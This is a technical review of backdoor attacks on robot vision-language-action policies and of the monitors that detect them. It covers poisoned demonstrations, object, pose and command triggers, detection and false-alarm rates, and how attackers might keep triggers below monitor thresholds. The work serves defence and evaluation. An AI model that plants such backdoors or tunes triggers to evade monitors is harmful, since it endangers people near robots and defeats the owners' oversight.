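Here μ is the normal average, and Σ records how much the values normally vary, separately and together. If each token had only one value, s would be the square of its distance from the average in standard deviations, so a token three standard deviations away would score 9. Bera selects tokens that have a high score and attract strong attention in the later layers. It masks these tokens, and a separate network reconstructs that part of the image.

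Li and colleagues ran 30 trials for each of four real-world tasks and two models, using a checkerboard trigger that covered 10% of the view. Bera reduced attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%, while task success without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Blocking the attack did not always let the robot complete its task. With one of the models, the robot completed its task in only 74% of triggered trials.

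Li and colleagues also tested the same attack with different triggers, on a task where the robot had to grasp a Fanta can. Bera worked well against a round block and the checkerboard, but a red bottle cap set off the backdoor more often despite the defence. They suggest that the cap was harder to detect because it fitted the scene. This is better evidence about the trigger's effect than a comparison between different attacks, but the three triggers may also have differed in size. They measured how often the attack still worked and don't give a detection rate for each trigger.

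### When the trigger is part of the task

Zhang and colleagues built a simpler defence for their industrial arms, where the triggers were common workshop objects. Their software learns from clean demonstrations which parts of the image belong to the task, such as the screws and containers. If the policy's attention falls on something elsewhere in the workspace, the software overwrites those pixels before the image reaches the policy.

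With the trigger present and the defence running, the attack occurred in 1 of 5 sorting runs. Without the defence, it had succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs on either arm. When the policy was instead retrained on some clean data, the attack still occurred in 3 or 4 of 5 runs. The defence slowed the work only slightly, from 32 task cycles in ten minutes to 29, on a small computer of the kind a factory might attach to a robot.

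With only five runs, a result of 1 in 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Zhang and colleagues also count all five runs as successful sorts, including, apparently, the one in which the attack occurred. The arm may have dropped the screw and picked it up again, but they don't explain this. They give no false-alarm rate either.

The defence assumes that triggers lie away from the task objects, which its software leaves untouched. A mug at the edge of the sorting bench fits this assumption, but the defence would miss a mark on a red block or an open drawer that the robot has to close. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the trigger on a task object or on the arm, but argue that the moving arm would often hide it from the camera and make the attack less reliable. That seems likely for a mark on the gripper, but less likely for a drawer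 that stays in full view.

### Learning what normal internal activity looks like

A detector can also learn a policy's normal internal behavior and flag departures from it, without looking for a suspicious region. *TMT* (October 2026) describes such a detector. The user runs the policy many times without a trigger and records its internal values. The policy may already contain a backdoor, as long as nothing activates it during these runs. Two additional networks then learn from the recordings.

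The first network learns what the tokens entering the main part of the policy normally look like, given the average of the tokens one step earlier. During training, the researchers mix random noise into each recorded input X, and the network f learns to predict the noise minus the input. Because the noise averages zero, the best guess for an input with no noise mixed in is −X. For a normal input, the network's output therefore almost cancels the input, and the score measures what remains:

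score = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (Nd)

N is the number of tokens and d is the number of values in each. The network's guess is worse for an unfamiliar input, so more remains.

The second network learns how the values normally change from one layer of the policy to the next. A trigger may barely alter the input and still change how the policy processes it. TMT raises an alarm when either network's score passes its own threshold, which the user sets from further trigger-free rollouts. A single alarm at any step flags the entire rollout.

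The second network can predict the change between any two neighbouring layers, but TMT monitors only one pair. After the first network flags a suspicious rollout on a familiar task and the second network's errors confirm that something is unusual, TMT chooses the pair with the greatest deviation.

### A patch and a box on unfamiliar tasks

A robot's owner can't record normal rollouts of every task the robot may do, so *TMT* tests detectors on tasks they have not seen. The researchers collected normal rollouts from three long household tasks in simulation and tested on the remaining tasks in the set. One attack was *BadVLA*, with a white patch as the trigger. Another, from *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack*, used a box with a toxic-warning label.

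The researchers also ran a version in which the detectors had seen normal rollouts of all the tasks, and a test on a real robot arm. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. ReDiffuser is a robot planning method that measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and the researchers used that measure as a detector.

| Detector | Patch, unseen tasks | Box, unseen tasks | Patch, all tasks seen | Box, all tasks seen | Box, real arm |
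|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 100% / 1.6% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 100% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 100% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 0% / 8.3% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 100% / 3.6% | 69.0% / 4.4% | 100% / 16.7% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 30.0% / 3.0% | 80.4% / 3.0% | Too slow to run |

The false-alarm rates differ between the patch and box attacks even though normal rollouts contain neither trigger. Each attack produces its own backdoored policy, and the researchers measured false alarms separately on each.

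On unseen tasks, TMT and TrustVLA detect the patch equally well but perform very differently against the box. In the box test, TrustVLA flags about half of the normal rollouts and fewer than a fifth of the attacked ones, so an alarm is evidence against an attack. Showing it every task in advance reduces the false alarms but doesn't help it find the attacks. *TrustVLA* reports much better results, but only for attacks that its method handles well. The TMT paper also used its own adaptations of the competing detectors, and someone with more at stake in TrustVLA might have made it perform better.

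TMT's 83.4% figure applies only to a robot whose backdoor has already activated once on a familiar task and left a flagged rollout behind. Nearly all the detections on unseen tasks came from the second network, which depends on a layer pair chosen after that earlier incident. For a first attack on an unfamiliar task, TMT would have to rely on the first network, which alone detected only 0.57% of the box attacks on unseen tasks. A first attack on a familiar task is much less of a problem, since the first network alone detected 95.4% of those.

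When TMT catches the box attack, it does so quickly. On unseen tasks, its first alarm came an average of 0.28 policy queries after the trigger appeared, where a query is one round of inputs and outputs. STRIP took 14 queries in the few cases it flagged, and by then the arm might already have been holding the box.

For the real-arm test, the researchers trained the detectors on two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others. In their demonstration, the instruction is to put a carrot in a pot, and the trigger is an eggplant. When the eggplant is present, the arm instead picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace. TMT flagged every attacked rollout and no normal one. This is encouraging, but RND, a much older and simpler novelty detector that uses the robot's own readings, scored exactly the same, so the test may have been fairly easy. The percentages in the paper also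 suggest there were only about 60 normal rollouts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%.

### How a good ranking can miss 96% of attacks

STRIP looks ineffective against the box on unseen tasks when judged by its detection rate of 4%, but excellent when judged by another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.94 for the box. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked rollout gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

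AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the detection rate also depends on the threshold the user chooses. Suppose five normal rollouts score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and five attacked ones score 6, 8, 9, 9 and 12. The attacked rollout scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one attacked and one normal rollout, so the AUC is 0.96. A threshold of 10 flags one of the five attacks, while a threshold of 7.5 flags four, and neither produces a false alarm.

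Something similar seems to have happened to STRIP. With all tasks seen, its AUC was 0.949, almost the same as before, so it ranked the rollouts about equally well in both tests. But its detection rate rose to 80.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The threshold set on three tasks was too strict for the others, which is also why STRIP raised no false alarms on them. The owner could correct the threshold by recording normal rollouts of each new task, but the task would then no longer be unseen.

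TrustVLA has a different problem with the box. It usually rated attacked rollouts as less suspicious than normal ones, with an AUC of 0.268 on unseen tasks and 0.325 with all tasks seen. Moving the threshold can't fix that. DUP-MS, a detector adapted from work on language models, had an AUC of 0.001 for the patch on unseen tasks, meaning that it ranked the attacked rollout as more normal in nearly every comparison. Reversing its score would have made it almost perfect, but a user with no examples of the attack would have no reason to do so.

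### The attack differs as well as the trigger

The comparison in the table can't establish that ordinary objects are harder to detect than patches, because the two attacks also make the robot do different things. The patch makes the arm move away from the task objects and fail the task, whereas the box changes the arm's goal but leaves its movements coherent. *TMT* suggests that this coherence may explain why detectors of abnormal behaviour perform poorly against the box.

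*BadVLA* trains the model to separate triggered images from normal ones internally, while the box attack relies on data poisoning alone. This separation presumably makes *BadVLA*'s backdoor easier to detect than the box attack's when a monitor checks the model's internal activity.

Two other results suggest that TrustVLA's success depends more on the type of attack than on whether the trigger is a solid object. *TrustVLA* reports a test on a real arm with a purple wooden block as the trigger for *BadVLA*. With the block in view, the arm completed 1 of 30 attempts at each of two tasks. When TrustVLA repaired the images, the arm completed 15 and 24, close to the 17 and 28 it completed without the block. So TrustVLA can counter a physical trigger when the attack is disruptive.

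TrustVLA can also fail when the trigger exists only in the image data. The third attack in *TMT*'s comparison combines the word "carefully" in the instruction with a red dot drawn into the picture, and makes the robot open its gripper. On unseen tasks, TrustVLA flagged 0.4% of attacked rollouts and 0.4% of normal ones, while TMT detected 73.6% of attacked rollouts with no false alarms. Although the dot may be harder to find than the white patch for unrelated reasons, and the purple-block test measured task completion rather than detection, these results don't fit a simple division into detectable patches and undetectable objects.

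A better experiment would test the patch and the box each in two versions, one where the trigger disrupts the robot's movement and one where it causes a competent theft. *BadVLA* already has a version with a red mug, but *TMT*'s tests used only the patch. Until somebody runs this comparison, Bera's difficulty with the bottle cap is the more direct evidence that fitting the scene makes a trigger harder for software to detect, but it comes from only one task.

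### False alarms when attacks are rare

TMT's results against the box look good until one asks how often a robot is likely to be attacked. If a is the share of rollouts that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then the chance that an alarm is genuine is

aD / (aD + (1 − a)F)

If 10 of 10,000 rollouts were attacks, TMT would flag about 8 of them and 856 of the 9,990 normal rollouts, based on its rates for the box on unseen tasks. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. If a robot made 100 attempts a day, its supervisor would get eight or nine false alarms daily and a correct one about every twelve days, so most supervisors would probably stop investigating alarms well before the first correct one.

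The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Detecting all 10 attacks would hardly change the share of alarms that are genuine. But when all tasks are seen, the false-alarm rate is 0.6%, so TMT would raise about 60 false alarms and flag 9 or 10 attacks. About one alarm in seven would be genuine. An owner who keeps the robot to a fixed set of tasks and records normal rollouts of each therefore gets far fewer false alarms.

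The high false-alarm rate may also be specific to one model. In simulated tests of the box attack on two other VLA models, TMT detected 87.7% and 83.3% of attacks, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 0.67%. These false-alarm rates are consistent with a sample of 300 normal rollouts. Zero false alarms in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, or 100 false alarms in 10,000 normal rollouts, which still matters when attacks are this rare.

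The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the system responds. If the robot stops, somebody has to restart it. If the software paints over part of the image and carries on, as TrustVLA and Bera do, nobody loses any time, but a mistaken repair could in principle erase a tool or a person's hand from the image the policy acts on.

Someone also has to decide whether each alarm is genuine, and an added object can still expose the attack at this stage. A supervisor who finds a box with a toxic-warning label on the bench after an alarm has good reason to investigate, while one who finds a colleague's mug will probably assume the software raised a false alarm.

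## Automated checks on the robot's state and actions

A trigger that adds no object to the scene still has to reach the policy through one of its inputs. If the trigger is an arm's starting pose, for example, the policy receives it as a set of joint angles. The attacker can't disguise the pose by giving the policy normal angles, because the policy would then behave normally. An automated check that reads the same angles therefore has access to the trigger, although it may not be able to tell the attacker's pose from ordinary variation.

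The attack can also be detected from the policy's output, because the backdoor has to produce the wrong movements. A mug and a raised elbow can both trigger the same error, such as putting a red block in the blue tray, so a program that checks only the movements could detect both attacks equally well.

### The same tests for a pose and a patch

In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy ran the same tests on Guo and colleagues' starting-pose attack and *BadVLA*'s patch attack. They rebuilt both attacks on SmolVLA, using recordings from the SO-100, a small arm with six joints. In one dataset the arm sorts red and blue cubes into two boxes, and in the other it puts a pink Lego brick in a transparent box. The tests used the actions the policy predicted for recorded frames, so no arm carried them out.

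Three of the tests examine the predicted actions:

- The outlier test learns from 100 actions that the policy predicted without the trigger. Each action consists of six numbers, one per joint. Software called an isolation forest splits these actions into groups at random values, over and over. An action that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as an outlier. The threshold lets about 10% of normal actions count as outliers.
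- The shift test compares the triggered actions as a group with the normal ones. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups for each joint and flags the attack if the average exceeds 1.
- The repetition test gives the policy the same triggered input twice. It flags the attack if the second output matches the attacker's intended action in more than 30% of frames.

Syeda and Elmahallawy also ran STRIP, which blends other pictures into the camera image and flags an input if the output varies too little. In their test, the threshold was half the variance measured without the trigger.

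| Measure | Pose, sorting | Pose, Lego brick | Patch, sorting | Patch, Lego brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 86% | 74% | 38% | 82% |
| Outlier test: triggered frames flagged | 98% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Shift test: flagged above 1 | 109.9 | 61.4 | 123.2 | 103.6 |
| Repetition test: flagged above 30% | 80% | 79% | 41% | 80% |
| STRIP: flagged below 0.5 | 0.93 | 16.45 | 1.24 | 0.11 |

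All three action tests flagged both the pose attack and the patch attack on both datasets. The outlier test gave slightly different results for the two attacks, but with 100 frames per dataset, the differences could easily be chance. The pose attack was therefore no harder for these tests to detect even though it adds no object to the scene, because they detect the robot's misbehaviour rather than the trigger.

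The triggered actions were also far from the normal ones, by 13.6 to 19.0 units on average, on a scale based on how much each joint's actions normally vary. Guo and colleagues trained their policy to reverse its normal actions, which probably explains the distance for the pose attack. If an action is a target position for each joint, the reverse of 60 degrees is minus 60 degrees, and the arm may never go there during the task.

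An attack can also look abnormal without achieving its aim. On the sorting task, the patch led to the attacker's intended action in only 38% of frames, but the outlier test flagged 98%.

### What each test requires

A robot's owner could run the outlier test without knowing anything about the trigger, since it needs only normal runs. The shift and repetition tests need triggered inputs, and the repetition test also needs the attacker's intended action. These two tests show that the attacks change the policy's output consistently, but not that an owner would have discovered either attack.

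If the arm drops a block for no clear reason, the owner could still feed the logged inputs back into the policy to see whether the same wrong movement recurs. The log would have to include the joint readings, because replaying only the camera images would leave out a pose trigger and the policy would probably behave normally.

A high score on the shift test does not prove that there is a backdoor, however. When Syeda and Elmahallawy rebuilt Xu and colleagues' attack, it never succeeded but still scored 54.3 and 32.2. The triggered inputs evidently changed the policy's actions, but not in the way the attacker wanted.

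The outlier test would need a stricter alarm rule in practice. Syeda and Elmahallawy measured its results per frame, but a policy may produce 20 action chunks in one rollout. If each chunk had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 88% of normal rollouts would contain at least one. The owner could instead wait for five alarms in a row. At a detection rate of 97% per chunk, five consecutive triggered chunks would set off the alarm 86% of the time, while five consecutive normal chunks would do so 1 time in 100,000. In a real rollout, false alarms would be more common than that, because neighbouring chunks are similar, so one unusual chunk often follows another.

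### Why STRIP missed the pose

In theory, working on images should have helped STRIP detect the trigger in the joint readings, although it also seems to explain why STRIP missed it. STRIP blends other pictures into the camera image but leaves the joint readings intact, so the pose trigger survives every blend. If the trigger fully controlled the output, the output would hardly vary, and STRIP would flag the input.

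More likely, the backdoor reverses the arm's normal movement, which depends on the camera image, so the reversed movement changes when the image does. This fits the ratio of 0.93 on the sorting task, where the output varied about as much with the trigger as without it, but it doesn't explain the ratio of 16.45 on the other task. Some of the blended pictures may have switched the backdoor off, making the output jump between normal and reversed movements, but Syeda and Elmahallawy don't discuss this.

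### How far the results apply to a real arm

Syeda and Elmahallawy fed the altered pose to the policy as data at every step, regardless of the arm's actual position. On a real arm, the starting pose disappears from the joint readings as soon as the arm moves, so the policy might return to normal partway through the task and output fewer unusual actions. Guo and colleagues' paper is unclear on this point because it describes the policy's input as the initial pose in one place and the current pose in another.

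The re-test also had no untampered policy for comparison. An untampered policy might also output strange actions if it received the same altered pose, since untampered models performed badly in Fei and colleagues' tests when starting positions changed. If so, an alarm would be weaker evidence of a backdoor, though an owner would still want to know about the strange actions.

Both attacks were reproductions, and the original researchers' versions might have worked better or looked less extreme. Syeda and Elmahallawy also designed their own attacks to be less noticeable to some of these tests, so an action check can't be relied on to detect every backdoor.

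### Other ways to monitor movement

RND, the simple detector in *TMT* that uses only the robot's own readings, has two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output from normal robot readings. When the readings are unfamiliar, the prediction is poor and RND raises an alarm.

RND can't detect *BadVLA*'s white patch directly, but on familiar tasks it flagged 99.2% of the patch attacks and 85.8% of the attacks that used a box as the trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 3.4% in both cases. It must have responded to the way the arm moved, so its alarms came late. The first came an average of 14.5 policy queries after the patch appeared, whereas TMT raised its alarm at once.

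RND failed on unfamiliar tasks. It flagged 1.43% of the patch attacks and 8.57% of the normal rollouts, so it was no better than guessing. Nobody has published a test of RND against a pose trigger. To use it against one, an owner would presumably also have to record normal runs of each task first.

Some monitors use only the policy's actions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built one to predict ordinary failures. It relies on the fact that many policies plan several movements ahead and then plan again before carrying them all out, so two plans cover some of the same moments. The monitor measures how much the plans disagree:

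disagreement = average of (old planned value − new planned value)²

If the old plan puts a joint at 30 degrees and the new one puts it at 34, that joint contributes 16. The monitor also measures the overall size of the planned movements, because oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small network learns from successful and failed rollouts how these two numbers relate to failure.

Using only the first quarter of a rollout, the monitor ranked a failing attempt as riskier than a successful one 71–76% of the time on unseen tasks. Its default threshold allows false alarms in up to 15% of successful rollouts. The researchers did not test it on backdoors. It might detect an arm that keeps changing its plan, but it could miss one that smoothly carries a block to the wrong tray. It could also miss the attacks that An and colleagues designed to resemble normal motion.

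Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, did design an action monitor for backdoors. It compares the probability p that a policy gives to each possible action with the average μ and standard deviation σ from normal runs:

drift = ½ Σ ((p − μ) / σ)²

By default, the software intervenes only after five consecutive alarms. It then replaces about half of the policy's actions with typical normal ones.

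In one test by Yu and colleagues, two simulated figures competed, and the trigger was a sequence of the opponent's movements. The backdoored player won 48.7% of contests without the trigger and 18.3% with it. With the defence running, it won 47.8% despite the trigger. The result shows that a defence based on actions can work against a trigger that adds no object. But all the tests were in games and simulated contests, and the method needs a record of normal behaviour that may go out of date. Yu and colleagues leave to future work the problem of attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

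### Checking the pose before the arm moves

An action monitor can respond only once the policy has produced a wrong action. A check of the starting pose could stop the arm beforehand. Such a check would measure how far each joint is from its usual starting angle, relative to how much that angle normally varies:

score = (t₁/σ₁)² + (t₂/σ₂)² + … + (t₆/σ₆)²

Here t is a joint's distance from its average starting angle, and σ is the standard deviation of its normal starting angles.

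If the six joint angles vary independently and follow bell curves, normal starts score 6 on average and 99.9% of them score below 22.5, which can serve as the limit. The table shows the result for some invented shifts.

| Attacker's shift | Normal variation per joint (σ) | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° at all six joints | 0.5° | 96 | Yes |
| 2° at one joint | 0.5° | 16 | No |
| 0.5° at all six joints | 0.5° | 6 | No |
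| 2° at all six joints | 2° | 6 | No |

A 2-degree shift in the arm's starting position is obvious only at a bench where that position hardly varies. Guo and colleagues don't report their shifts in degrees, so we can't tell whether they would exceed the limit. They say their trigger is reliable partly because the initial state tends to stay the same even across different environments. That consistency would also make the trigger easier for this check to detect.

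The check would produce few false alarms. If 0.1% of normal starts exceed the limit, a robot that starts 100 times a day would trigger one false alarm every ten days on average. In practice the joints would not vary independently, because someone who nudges the upper arm may move the shoulder and elbow together. The formula can account for this if the owner has recorded enough normal starts.

An attacker could try to stay below the limit with a smaller shift, but the policy also has to distinguish the triggered pose from normal starts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn a trigger that is too small. If the attacker's pose varies from day to day as much as normal starts do, the check would flag the shift of 0.5 degrees at all six joints about 6% of the time. But even a policy that had learned the exact direction of the shift would confuse triggered and normal starts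 about 11% of the time. The backdoor would misfire during ordinary work, or often fail to activate when the attacker wanted it to.

There seems to be no published test of such a check against a pose trigger.

### False readings and unusual poses

A camera can help to distinguish an arm set in an unusual pose from false joint angles fed to the policy. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) describes a check for robots that repeat a fixed task. Software estimates the joint angles from an overhead camera and subtracts them from the angles that the joint sensors report. It learns how large the difference normally is, so an unusually large one suggests that somebody has altered the data.

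This check could expose a pose trigger delivered the way Syeda and Elmahallawy delivered it, because the policy would receive angles that didn't match the arm in the picture. It would not detect the technician in Guo and colleagues' scenario, who physically moves the arm, because the camera and the sensors would show the same unusual pose. A false shift smaller than the error in the camera's estimate could also go undetected.

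Checks for false robot data predate VLA models. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) reports average rates of 0.86% for false alarms and 0.97% for missed attacks. One of its test attacks shifted a robot's reported position by 10 centimetres. These rates are weak evidence that such checks would catch triggers like the technician's pose, because the readings in that case are true.

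### Foot contact

The trigger in *StepTrigger* appears in the readings from a legged robot's feet. To produce it, someone has to add a patch of small stones or low spikes to the floor of a simulated room. When the robot crosses the patch, its planning model is meant to choose a destination near a blue cylinder that stands in for a person.

The researchers tested the model's choices on 240 recorded samples:

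| Samples | Intended behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | Behave normally | 79 of 80 (98.75%) |
| Other unusual foot contact, such as a collision or sudden stop | Behave normally | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| Walking over the patch | Head for the cylinder | 61 of 80 (76.25%) |

The backdoor might have several chances to activate while the robot crosses the patch, so the rate for a complete crossing could be higher. The researchers ran some complete simulated walks as demonstrations but did not measure a success rate for them.

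A log of foot forces and contacts would record the trigger, but also many harmless events that look similar. Only 124 of the 1,435 samples of unusual contact that the researchers collected came from the patch. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unusual contact would be wrong more than 90% of the time, even in data collected to study the trigger. The researchers leave it to future work to build a monitor that can distinguish the patch from ordinary rough ground.

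The log of chosen destinations may be more useful. The backdoor has to send the robot towards the cylinder, so a program could flag any destination too close to a person, without examining the feet. A bystander could also notice the patch.

### Past commands

*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025) used the robot's own past commands as the trigger. A language model steered a simulated four-legged robot out of a room, and a certain rare sequence of three movements made it stop. With the trigger, the robot failed to leave the room in 269 of 270 trials. In the other trial, it started so close to the door that it got out before the trigger occurred. Without the trigger, it failed to leave in 30 of 270 trials, or about 11%.

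Obidov and colleagues call the attack exceptionally difficult to detect and argue that the trigger exists only in the robot's internal memory. But that memory is a list of commands, so an owner who can log the commands would have the complete trigger. A bystander could also watch the robot make the three movements, but would have little reason to find them odd.

In the experiment, the researchers inserted the sequence into the command history by hand. A program that compared the history with the robot's actual movements could have detected the mismatch. If the robot actually made the movements, the two would match, and the program would have to detect that the sequence itself was unusual.

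Obidov and colleagues suggest a monitor that learns which sequences are normal and flags improbable ones, but they did not test it. False alarms could be a problem because a robot can have many rare sequences. With six possible movements, there are 216 sequences of three. Suppose 50 of them each occur once in 10,000 steps of normal operation, and the attacker picks one as the trigger. A monitor that flagged all 50 would detect the trigger every time but also raise a false alarm about once every 200 steps.

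The command that follows the trigger may be easier to judge. In these experiments, the robot received a summary of the openings around it and had instructions to head for the nearest one. A log of both the summary and the commands would contain an order to stop while the robot still had an open door to reach.

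## Discovery in training data and acceptance tests

Runtime monitors help only once the robot is in use, but an owner may find a backdoor earlier, while reviewing the demonstrations or testing the finished policy. At these stages, the owner may easily find a trigger that nobody would notice at the bench, or miss one that would be conspicuous there.

### What the demonstrations show

Suppose an attacker has slipped five recordings into a set of 500 for the sorting arm. In all five, a mug stands near the trays and the arm puts a red block in the blue tray. An inspector who replays only one of them sees a mistake that could be accidental. Comparing all five with the correct recordings reveals that the mug appears only when the arm makes the wrong movement, which is a clue even though mugs are ordinary objects. If the owner's correct recordings also contained similar mugs, the clue would be weaker,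 but so would the backdoor, because the policy would learn from those recordings to ignore mugs.

The inspector first has to come across the tampered recordings. Bühler and Schutera had 3 tampered episodes among 323, so an inspector who replayed 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the three. Replaying all 323 would take 81 minutes. These particular episodes would be hard to miss because the picture stays frozen for the full fifteen seconds and the instruction contains an odd word.

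The community data behind SmolVLA is a larger collection, with 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Bühler and Schutera calculate that tampering with the same 1% share would affect about 230 episodes. They recommend research on dataset audits and on software that detects abnormal movements, but leave open how few tampered episodes an auditor could still detect.

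### Dirty labels and clean labels

Researchers who study image classifiers distinguish two ways of tampering with training data. In dirty-label poisoning, an example's label does not match its content, as when a photograph of an employee in sunglasses is labeled with the chief executive's name. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so every photograph labeled with the chief executive's name shows the chief executive, but the attacker has changed something else in the picture.

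Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, argue that human inspectors can detect physical-trigger attacks that use dirty labels, especially when all the mislabelled pictures contain the same visible object. Their attack instead keeps the object out of the training data and makes faint changes to 26–30 correctly labelled pictures, less than 0.3% of the dataset. A real object then activates the backdoor in the trained classifier.

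Three versions of the attack were tested on face recognition and on telling animals apart. The table compares them with mislabelled pictures of the real trigger, in the harder setting where the victim retrains the whole network.

| Trigger | Dirty labels | Clean labels, best version | Clean labels, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses on a face | 99.5% | 99.3% | 65.8% |
| Fake beard on a face | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
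| Tennis ball with a cat | 73.0% | 75.3% | 26.9% |
| Phone with a cat | 56.4% | 61.5% | 2.2% |

So a visible object can be a reliable trigger even though no inspector could have found it in the data. Such reliability was unusual, since *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as generally needing more tampered data and succeeding less often. The new results depend on the attacker knowing what type of network the victim will use. When Dao and colleagues prepared the tennis-ball attack for one type and tried it on another, it succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. Preparing it for four types at once raised success on those four to 37–94%.

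The changes to the pictures may themselves leave traces. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) concede in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the study, that stronger changes leave clearly visible artefacts. They developed a smoother change and judged it by PSNR, but did not test it on human viewers.

They also ran four programs that filter training data. One removed 97.3% of the tampered pictures, along with 19.8% of the clean ones, and stopped the attack completely. Another removed 73% of the tampered pictures, but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. These figures come from a single pair of faces, but they suggest that finding most of the tampered data may achieve nothing if the inspector only deletes those pictures and uses the rest. An inspector who rejects the whole dataset after the first find is much better off.

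### From photographs to demonstrations

The closest test on a policy that learned from demonstrations used a driving game. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a small red patch to 2.31% of all frames, using only frames where the demonstrator was accelerating, and left the recorded actions unchanged. With the patch in view, the poisoned policy accelerated 96.5% of the time, compared with 30.8% for an untampered policy. In normal play, the poisoned policy averaged 839 points and the untampered one 841.

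Every recorded action in that dataset was correct, so an inspector who looked only for driving mistakes would find none. The attack works because an action that is right in one place can be wrong in another. For example, accelerating is fine on a straight road but may be disastrous in a bend. This kind of clean-label attack leaves the trigger visible, so an inspector could find the patch by checking what the accelerating frames have in common.

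In the equivalent case on the sorting bench, a mug appears only in demonstrations with blue blocks. Every recording is correct, but the policy might still learn that a mug means the blue tray. This is doubtful, because the colour of the block already explains the movement. In 2026 tests by Dao and colleagues, simply adding correctly labelled examples that contained the trigger gave an attack success rate of at most 0.1%. The red patch worked much better in the driving game, perhaps because it looked identical in every frame.

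No published work seems to have tested the better-hidden attack, in which the object never appears in the training data, on a robot policy. The attack may not transfer easily from face classifiers to robots. A face classifier chooses from a list of names, and the attacker makes it mistake one person for another. A robot arm's policy has no such list, and it outputs a long series of movements that depend on where everything is. The classifier results show that a physical trigger can work even when the training data looks clean, but not how often an attacker could achieve this with a robot arm.

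### When the recorded actions contradict the video

A pose trigger adds no object for an inspector to find, but the tampered recordings could still reveal the attack. Guo and colleagues had 100 recordings for each task and tampered with 10% of them. Each recording contained a 30-second video, an instruction and the arm's joint readings. If they left the video unchanged when they reversed the actions, it shows the arm carrying a block to the bin while the recorded actions send the arm the other way.

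A program that compared the two might therefore expose the attack, though this is an inference. Guo and colleagues did not test such a check, and no one else seems to have published a test of one.

The check would estimate from the video how each joint moved, and compare the estimate with the record:

mismatch = average of (recorded movement − estimated movement)²

Suppose a joint turns 5 degrees between two frames, and the estimate is 6. The mismatch, measured as the squared difference, is 1 for an unaltered record of 5 and 121 for a reversed record of −5. When the joint barely moves, reversal changes little and the error in the estimate hides it, but few useful demonstrations consist only of tiny movements.

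Software for this already exists, although it was built for other purposes. An inverse dynamics model infers from a video which actions produced it. *EVO-WAM* (2026) uses one to verify that robot videos and actions match. The model's training data included failed attempts, because they still show correctly what the actions did. That should help an inspector avoid false alarms on clumsy but legitimate demonstrations. *RoboCurate* (2026) uses a similar model to label computer-generated videos with actions.

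These estimates are often poor. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that they typically aren't accurate enough for robots to learn delicate tasks from, and that the models generalise badly to situations unlike their training data. However, reversal is a large error, and some evidence suggests that large errors are noticeable. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026) planted 14 kinds of fault in the actions they gave to a model that predicts what a moving robot's camera will record, then compared its predictions with the real video. Correct actions gave an error of about 0.14. Reversing the actions raised it by 0.513, the most of any fault, while delaying them by one step raised it by only 0.006. They were studying coding mistakes in navigation software, so the result supports a check on robot arms only indirectly.

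The inspector may not need the video. If the shoulder reading climbs from 10 to 40 degrees while the recorded actions should lower the shoulder, the readings and actions don't match. An attacker could reverse the readings too, but then neither would match the video. The version that Syeda and Elmahallawy rebuilt looks even easier to find, because its readings show no movement while the camera images show the arm moving.

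All of these checks fail if the wrong movement really took place. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 simulated demonstrations with ones the robot had actually carried out, and confirmed that images and actions matched. A consistency check would presumably pass all five. The movement still disagrees with the instruction, but an inspector has to understand the task to see that. An attacker could plant a pose trigger the same way, by starting the arm in the altered pose and steering it wrongly. A person could notice the failed demonstration in the video but might blame a careless operator.

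To someone inspecting the data, how the attacker produced the wrong actions probably matters more than whether the trigger adds an object. Reversed actions would be just as inconsistent with an unaltered video if the trigger were an added object, such as a mug.

### Triggers that turn up by accident

An acceptance test can reveal a backdoor if the trigger happens to be there. Let p be the share of scenes that contain the trigger and n the number of test runs. One run lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears at least once is

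1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of scenes with the trigger | Chance that it appears in 200 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | About 600 |
| 0.01% | 2% | About 30,000 |

An attacker who picks an ordinary mug because it blends in therefore risks having one appear in the tests by chance. A traffic cone on the sorting bench would almost certainly not appear in the tests, but everybody would ask about it when the attacker put it there. Even the rare trigger is unlikely to stay dormant for long. If it has a 0.01% chance of appearing by accident in each attempt, a robot that makes 100 attempts a day has a 97% chance of encountering it at least once in a year.

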